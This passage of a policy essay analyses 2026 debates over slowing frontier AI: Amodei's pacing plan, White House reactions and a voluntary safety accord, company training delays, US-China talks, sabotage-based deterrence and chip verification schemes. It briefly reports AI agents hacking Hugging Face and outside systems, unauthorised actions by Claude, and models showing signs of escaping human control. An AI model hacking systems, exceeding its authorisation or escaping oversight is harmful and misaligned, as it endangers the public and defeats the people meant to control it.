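On 12 September Amodei published a plan with three parts. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Third, democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

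His rivals mostly agreed, which was unusual. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated support, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training AI, did not. He thinks the dangers are overblown.

Trump rejected the idea the next day. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters, adding that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". On Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports. He also argued that winning would itself help deal with the risks, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

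Trump cited America's lead as a reason not to slow down, even though a lead is what would let the country slow down without falling behind. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was a little more open to safety measures but warned that America would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate. Neither man said how large a lead would change his position.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, wrote instead that the companies should slow down if their unreleased models were that frightening, and "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission. He suspected that they were worried about being sued for the damage their products might do.

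Sacks is right that a company can delay its own model, as Anthropic later did, but he overlooks how hard it is for rivals to delay together. American competition law can treat an agreement to do so as a cartel, and Amodei had acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help. Fear of lawsuits is also a good reason to be careful, since liability law is supposed to encourage caution.

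### A morally binding agreement

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord at the White House on what Trump calls "super intelligence". Under the accord, each company developing frontier models should have controls to monitor the models, an internal team and an outside auditor to check those controls, and an independent board committee to make sure problems are fixed. The controls should cover hacking by the models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

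Nothing in the accord requires anyone to slow down. It is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

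The accord does include outside scrutiny, which Amodei had asked for 17 days earlier. Amodei has long argued that a leading company can set an example that rivals will copy to attract staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". On this view, a company can use a lead for safety without giving any of it up, but he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. The accord is some evidence that examples spread, although a visiting auditor may see much less than an evaluator who works in the building.

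### The delay that Washington ordered

The Trump administration had itself forced a delay three months earlier. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's statement, and covered the company's own foreign employees. An American official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

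Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the department that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Late in June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos again to defend critical infrastructure, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

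Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after deciding that it had similar capabilities. This suggests that they were worried about the models themselves and were not just targeting Anthropic, which the administration had blacklisted in February. Altman accepted the need for testing but disliked the government choosing his customers.

The order was a safety measure in a limited sense, because it was aimed at misuse by foreigners. It did not require Anthropic to train its models more slowly or more carefully. It also made the model harder for Chinese companies to copy, so it protected the American lead at least as much as it used that lead for safety. Still, the episode shows that the government can hold back a frontier model within a day under existing laws.

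### What Anthropic did in November

Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company was delaying its next training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using a new model to develop more capable ones. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment. Anthropic is also holding back new models from general release until it has better filters against misuse.

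OpenAI had similarly halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

The blog Tech Trenches gives the harshest account of Anthropic's measures. It points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or will see when it starts. The delay was not entirely new either, since Anthropic had told investors in October that it had put off a training run by more than a month to make its models harder to steal. It listed this among the risks to its business. As the blogger concedes, the same document is also a reason to believe the delay is real, because a company can get into serious legal trouble for a false statement to investors.

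Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the six-week delay was announced. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy the shares. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, though they clearly did not panic.

Anthropic made a bigger sacrifice earlier in the year and talked about it less. It withheld its Mythos model from the public between February and June because the model was skilled at hacking. In October Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The benefit is easier to confirm than his estimate, since the makers of Firefox used their early access to fix flaws.

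### How much of the lead did anyone give up?

The table lists the main delays of 2026, with rough estimates of how much they shortened the American lead over China. The November estimates draw on Lifland's forecasts.

| Delay | Length | Main reason | Likely cost to the lead over China | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Mythos from the public | Four months | Misuse for hacking | Little, since research continued | Ended in June |
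| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Under three weeks | National security | Little | Government lifted it |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks at most | Fixed term |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by Claude | A few weeks at most | Mostly over by September |
| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Researchers' safety concerns | Little | OpenAI decides |
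| Anthropic postpones a training run | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | A few days | Anthropic decides |
| Anthropic's wait before research use | 14 days per model | Risk of AI building its successor too fast | About two weeks | Anthropic decides |
| Anthropic holds back general releases | Open-ended | Misuse | Little | Anthropic decides |

Half of these delays held back releases or access rather than training or research. That kind of delay costs a company sales but does little to reduce its country's lead. When Anthropic held back Mythos, the gain probably went to its American competitors.

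Even a long halt in research at one company would set the country back only slightly. Suppose the leading American laboratory stops for six months while another is one month behind it. After a month the second laboratory reaches the same level and carries on, so the United States loses one month of progress rather than six. The national delay can never be longer than the gap between the top two companies.

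A pause by one company uses little of the national lead, which is a good answer to people who call such a pause a gift to China. Unfortunately, the pause also has little benefit. If a second laboratory soon builds the same dangerous system, the world gains a month, plus whatever the first laboratory learned and was willing to share. Only an industry-wide slowdown would use much of the lead, and so far the government has not asked for one.

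Nearly all the delays are also easy to reverse. Rebuilding the germ weapons stockpile that Nixon destroyed would have taken years, whereas Anthropic can begin its training run tomorrow if it changes its mind. Being able to reverse a delay probably makes companies more willing to try one, but it also means that a rival's new model or a bad quarter could end it.

### A gift to China, or a gesture?

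The argument that slowing down helps China is strongest when the whole industry would slow down. Amodei has tried to answer it by proposing that the slowdown last no longer than the lead and that export controls stay in place. He also rejects a full stop because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Trump and Johnson have not explained why a slowdown within those limits would lose the race. They may reasonably doubt that anyone can measure the lead accurately enough to end the slowdown in time, since published estimates differ by months.

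Sacks also accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from newer competitors. The accusation has some merit, because a company near the front benefits if everybody has to slow down equally and it keeps its lead. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Leaders who call for regulation probably don't expect it to bankrupt them. But a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have no reason to delay its own models first. Nvidia also has money at stake, since it would sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

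The critics who think all this is too little have the better evidence. The longest delay in training was about six weeks, and Lifland expects it to postpone dangerous AI by two or three days. On the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Trump was not serious about the risks. Trump's administration has also been extending the lead and putting it to military use, by tightening the rules on renting chips to China and ordering the military to adopt new models within 30 days.

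OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, seems to see the problem too. He has delayed selling shares to the public until the company can "make confident safety decisions", presumably because shareholders would object to some of those decisions. Anthropic sold shares to the public anyway, after warning buyers that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors. Its next long delay will show how patient those buyers are. The evaluators now working inside the company could at least tell the public when the training run actually starts.

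## Does a lead help or hinder an agreement between rivals?

If the United States and China agreed to slow down together, both could spend years on alignment without either falling behind. Amodei's September plan ends with an attempt to reach such an agreement, and Lifland doubts that the risk can become very small without one. Supporters of an American lead say it would get China to negotiate, while critics say it would frighten China into racing harder or attacking the American projects.

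### Bargaining from in front

Anthropic argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed while America has a large advantage, and Fist and colleagues make a similar argument. A country that expects to lose a race should be willing to concede more to end it. China might accept inspections in return for chips, for example. A country with a one-year lead also has time for slow negotiations.

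The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 is a good example of a lead helping rivals reach an agreement. The United States had started a building programme that would have given it the world's strongest fleet, and Britain and Japan could not easily afford to keep up. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, offered to scrap 30 large warships, many of them unfinished, if the others made cuts too. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%, partly because American codebreakers were reading its diplomats' cables and knew it would accept the lower figure. The treaty limited battleships for more than a decade. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

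Hughes got his treaty because he was willing to give up ships. Around 1970 the United States was several years ahead of the Soviet Union in fitting one missile with several warheads that could hit separate targets. The Nixon administration offered to ban such missiles, but only with inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet Union caught up within a few years, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

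Trump has so far treated the US lead in AI more as Nixon treated the warheads, as something to keep rather than bargain away. A lead can give a government leverage in negotiations, but that leverage is of little use if the government does not want an agreement.

### Why a growing lead might frighten China

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why a country might fight a rival that was getting stronger, even if both would prefer a deal. Suppose China could get 40% of a disputed benefit by bargaining today, but only 10% once America had superintelligence. A damaging conflict now would leave China with 25%. China would prefer a permanent 40% share to fighting, but America could not credibly promise one, because nothing would stop America from cutting the share to 10% once it was stronger.

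A serious problem with Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States pull clearly ahead before offering China a deal is that China would have to trust a country that no longer needed its consent. An offer made before the United States pulled ahead would be more believable, especially if it gave China something it could keep, such as chips or inspectors in American data centres.

*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) warns that China's leaders might react drastically if they thought American AI threatened their rule. They might invade Taiwan sooner, attack the chip supply or merge China's AI companies into a national champion. Brundage and Werner think China could build a giant data centre for such a champion much faster than the United States could. They want the United States to reassure China's leaders that it will not use AI to undermine the Communist Party's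 authority at home.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that a country might attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to win. The essay also argues that American chip controls block any international safety regime. That claim is too strong, because the American and Chinese governments discussed AI safety in 2026 even as the controls were tightening. China's main responses to the controls, restricting rare earth exports and spending heavily on its own chips, have fallen far short of war. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody has been close to superintelligence during that time.

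The effect of a lead also depends greatly on what China's leaders believe AI will become. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes them as treating AI mainly as a means to economic strength, with less interest in human-level general AI than American developers have. If so, a seven-month American lead is a minor problem for China, which has little reason to attack or to make large concessions. If its leaders instead believed that falling behind in AI threatened China's survival, they would be desperate for an agreement, but they would also have more reason to attack as the American lead grew.

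### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think this fear could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It has four steps:

1. A country that gets close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it succeeds. If it controls the system, it can dominate them. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
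2. The rivals would therefore rather stop the project than wait to see what happens.
3. They have the means to stop it. A frontier data centre is large, depends on outside power and cooling, and employs people whom a spy could bribe or blackmail.
4. The leading country knows all this, so it does not make a bid for sole control.

A rival might begin by spying and then quietly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could escalate to openly hacking the data centre or its power supply, and finally to bombing it. To keep a small incident from becoming a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other in advance what would provoke an attack, and to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. Inspections, perhaps carried out by AI systems that reveal only whether someone has broken the rules, could show that an attack was unnecessary.

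Under this theory, a lead can still bring better products and better weapons, but it cannot bring a monopoly on superintelligence.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage, including Allied raids on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. These show that sabotage can delay a project. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If China or the United States sabotaged the other's AI project, it would be attacking a nuclear power.

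An example with invented numbers shows why the threat may not be credible. Suppose China thinks an American project has a 30% chance of ruining it, and that bombing the data centres would remove only a third of that danger, or 10 percentage points, because America would rebuild. If the attack also had a 15% chance of starting a nuclear war, which China considered as bad as being ruined, attacking would make no sense. If the danger rose to 60% as the project advanced, the attack would remove 20 points of risk and become worthwhile. The threat therefore becomes credible only late in the project, when there is least time to check whether the fear is justified.

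AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that China would also have to know how far the project had got. A satellite can photograph a new data centre, but it cannot show that researchers inside an old one have found a much better algorithm. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a stable standoff requires both sides to have enough visibility into each other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. A long lead could upset that balance. If American models found and fixed the security flaws in American data centres, Chinese hackers could no longer slow a project quietly, and China's remaining option would be a missile strike.

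*Against racing to AGI* predicts that deterrence of this kind will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will eventually make dangerous projects small enough to hide. Such deterrence also requires both governments to believe that their own projects are at risk. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* reaches the conclusion stated in its title. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, examines what would have to change before the threats could deter anyone. One requirement is a level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time.

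AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the danger of conflict comes from building superintelligence, not from the theory of deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* also accepts that an unrestrained race could lead to war. The reply is a fair answer to people who blame Hendrycks and colleagues for the danger, but it doesn't show that deterrent threats would work. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose warnings, remote data centres and inspections, which seem worth having even if deterrence fails.

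### A "Cold War playbook"

China's first reaction to Amodei's pacing proposal was hostile. On 13 September, the day after he published it, the *Global Times*, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran an editorial calling his essay a "Cold War playbook". The editorial accused Amodei of wanting to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global AI governance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

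ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports the editorial's claim that Amodei wanted to "strangle" Chinese AI to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown. The editorial listed three parts of this "hidden agenda": bans on selling China chips and chipmaking machines, action against distillation, and better protection against theft of model weights. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also criticised the stoking of fear and confrontation, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026).

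The list is accurate, but the agenda was not hidden, because Amodei had openly asked for all three measures. The accusation about the order of events is less fair, since Amodei wrote that his steps did not have to come strictly one after another. Still, a Chinese official would understandably be unimpressed by the offer, because America would slow down only as much as its lead allowed while working to lengthen that lead, and China would be no closer at the end.

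The *Global Times* may also have published its angry editorial to prepare for negotiations, since Trump and Xi were due to meet 11 days later. It argued that excluding China would make AI more likely to escape human control.

By November the official language about that risk was much stronger. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (title translated), an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's journal of theory, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

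The essay in a party journal suggests that Chinese leaders have at least heard of the risk of losing control of AI, though it is not a negotiating position and may have been written partly for foreign readers. Chinese officials can take that risk seriously and still suspect that Amodei is using it against them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The clearest agreement so far came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

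After the incidents of summer 2026, the two governments planned new talks on frontier AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The Center for American Progress urged them to discuss pacing explicitly, though it did not expect a treaty. Trump and Xi met in September and again in Shenzhen in November. The table separates the official announcements from what American officials said about the meetings.

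| Meeting | Official statements and announcements | What American officials said afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Officials presented it as a first for the two countries |
| Trump–Xi summit, September 2026 | The United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | – |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control" | Trump said both sides wanted "joint guardrails"; Bessent said humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI |

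Bessent's version would be the most important military commitment of the three if it were in writing, but Voice of America reported in November that it appeared in no statement released after the talks. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*. China's phrase could describe almost any policy. For example, a drone operator who marks out an area and lets the drone choose its targets could claim that a human was in control.

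Even the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that warns a president of an attack or recommends a response. Neither country was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles, so they gave up little by making the promise. The two countries also have no way to check each other's compliance.

The incident channel could be more useful. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese computers by accident, an early phone call might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But the channel only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

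Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since 2019. The participants have spent part of that time agreeing on definitions, which matters because a deal might depend on the meaning of "human control".

None of this shows whether a lead helps, because the United States was ahead during all of these meetings. Worry about accidents may have done more than American leverage to revive the talks in 2026.

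### Who signs rules on military AI?

Other governments have tried to set wider rules. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague, the United States launched its own political declaration, which asks countries to test military AI properly and keep it under responsible command. By April 2025 the declaration had 58 endorsements, according to Brundage and Werner. The endorsers included autocracies such as Bahrain, but not China or Russia. The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Its expert group in Geneva works by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

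| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Absent |
| American political declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Absent |
| UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | Voted against | Abstained | Voted against |
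| Summit declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The UN committee passed the 2025 resolution by 156 votes to 5. The United States and Israel voted against it with Russia, Belarus and North Korea. A year earlier, under Biden, the United States had voted for a similar resolution. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed in A Coruña.

On the whole, democracies are therefore more willing to sign, but the countries with the most advanced military AI often stay out, whatever their political system. An election changed the American position. None of these texts provides for inspectors, so a signature is weak evidence of how an army behaves. Ukraine, for example, signed while using self-steering drones.

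### Plan A and Plan B

The most detailed proposal for a deal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, AI advances quickly in the early 2030s. The two countries then pause mid-decade, when models are about as capable as human geniuses, to do alignment research. After that, they put millions of these systems to work.

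Verification relies on only a few companies making advanced chips. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of the chips and keep them in audited data centres called "whitesites". The project thinks the technology would take one or two years to develop. It also assumes that someone would need about ten years to build up enough computing power that inspectors cannot trace.

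Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would rerun short sections of the training to see whether they got the same snapshots. Inspectors could check a small random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 1,000 declared chips and inspectors examined a random 0.5% of all chips, the chance that their sample included none of those 1,000 would be 0.995^1000, or less than 1%.

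Sampling does nothing about undeclared chips. If speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Parrack's estimate, a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would move at about an eighth of the speed of a project with all of them. In ten years, it would make about 15 months of full-speed progress. That might be harmless early on but would be very dangerous if everyone else had paused just short of superintelligence, so inspections would have to improve as the pause approached.

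Inspections also threaten whoever is ahead. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a deal fails if the monitoring needed to catch cheating also reveals enough to weaken the country being monitored. The Baruch Plan had this problem because inspectors would have found bombing targets. In AI, an inspector who watches a training run might also learn how to copy it. The leader has more secrets to lose, so a longer lead may make it less willing to admit inspectors. Methods like Shavit's are valuable partly because machines could do much of the checking without showing the model to a foreign official.

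Many people doubt that either Washington or Beijing would agree to Plan A. Semafor compares it to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside greed and politics, though it notes that the plan leaves room for enormous economic growth. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would probably refuse because the plan offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Even perfect inspections would not settle the disagreement about who should be ahead.

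LawAI, a research institute, proposes avoiding that question with a joint American and Chinese laboratory that would give both countries the most powerful systems at the same time. Each side's scientists would see the other's work, which would make cheating inside the laboratory difficult. But America would give up its whole lead, and both governments would still need to make sure nobody was running a rival project elsewhere.

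Plan B applies if China refuses. America would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down as well. It would need auditors inside American companies, good protection against theft, and spies who could tell how far Chinese labs had got, but it would not need Chinese consent or inspectors in China. If the lead is between four and eight months, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a government could safely give up less than four months.

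Lifland wants the United States to start with a pause in AI research, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The United States would move to Plan B only if China seemed determined to race. A pause that sacrificed some of the American lead would answer the *Global Times* better than any assurance from Amodei. But the project itself estimates that China would catch up about a year after America stopped, and that the verification technology would take one to two years. Unless work on that technology began before the pause, the lead could be gone before the technology was ready.

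That is a good reason to start work on verification now. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the new dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways of checking compliance. This would barely reduce the lead and would be useful even if the first attempt at a deal failed.

Preparing to rely on a lead in case there is no agreement may make an agreement harder to reach. US chip controls give China a reason to negotiate, since a deal could relax them, but they also support the suspicion that the real aim is to keep China behind. Washington could reduce that suspicion by saying in advance which controls it would lift and what China would have to do first.

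### Do autocracies keep their promises?

Many Americans assume that China would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who are sceptical of AI arms control, argue that China benefits from treaties that foreign courts enforce while protecting its companies at home. Research on compliance partly supports the general worry, but the results are mixed.

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds found that democracies were less likely to break military alliances between 1816 and 1944. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) found that autocracies became more likely to break alliances when a new leader depended on different supporters, while democracies did not. But in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Gartzke and Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid in war.

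In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), James Morrow found that democracies complied better when they had ratified the relevant treaty, whereas ratification made little difference to autocracies. Both were more likely to comply if the enemy did too. This is some reason to prefer an agreement that lets each side respond quickly to cheating over one that relies on good faith.

The worst cheats in nuclear arms control have been autocracies. The International Atomic Energy Agency has formally found six countries in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All were autocracies when they broke the rules, though Romania's new government reported the violation after the dictatorship fell. But democracies may also get more lenient treatment. South Korean scientists secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, and the agency expressed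 serious concern but did not formally find South Korea in breach.

Countries also choose which agreements to sign, so these comparisons can mislead. A government that signs only agreements to do what it already intended will have an excellent record of compliance. And there are few arms control treaties, most of them between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, so they provide little evidence for predicting China's behaviour.

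Democracies have their own weakness, which is that they openly leave agreements after elections. In 2018 Donald Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal that Barack Obama had made with Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask whether the next president would honour a slowdown. A treaty would be harder to drop than a presidential promise, but it would need 67 votes in the Senate.

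The United States would therefore worry most about secret Chinese projects, while China would worry that the United States might later withdraw. Inspections can deal with much of the first danger because a large data centre is hard to hide, but they can't establish what American voters will want in four years. China would probably want the deal to keep it close enough behind the United States to recover if the Americans withdrew. The longer the American lead at signing, the more of it China would ask the United States to give up.
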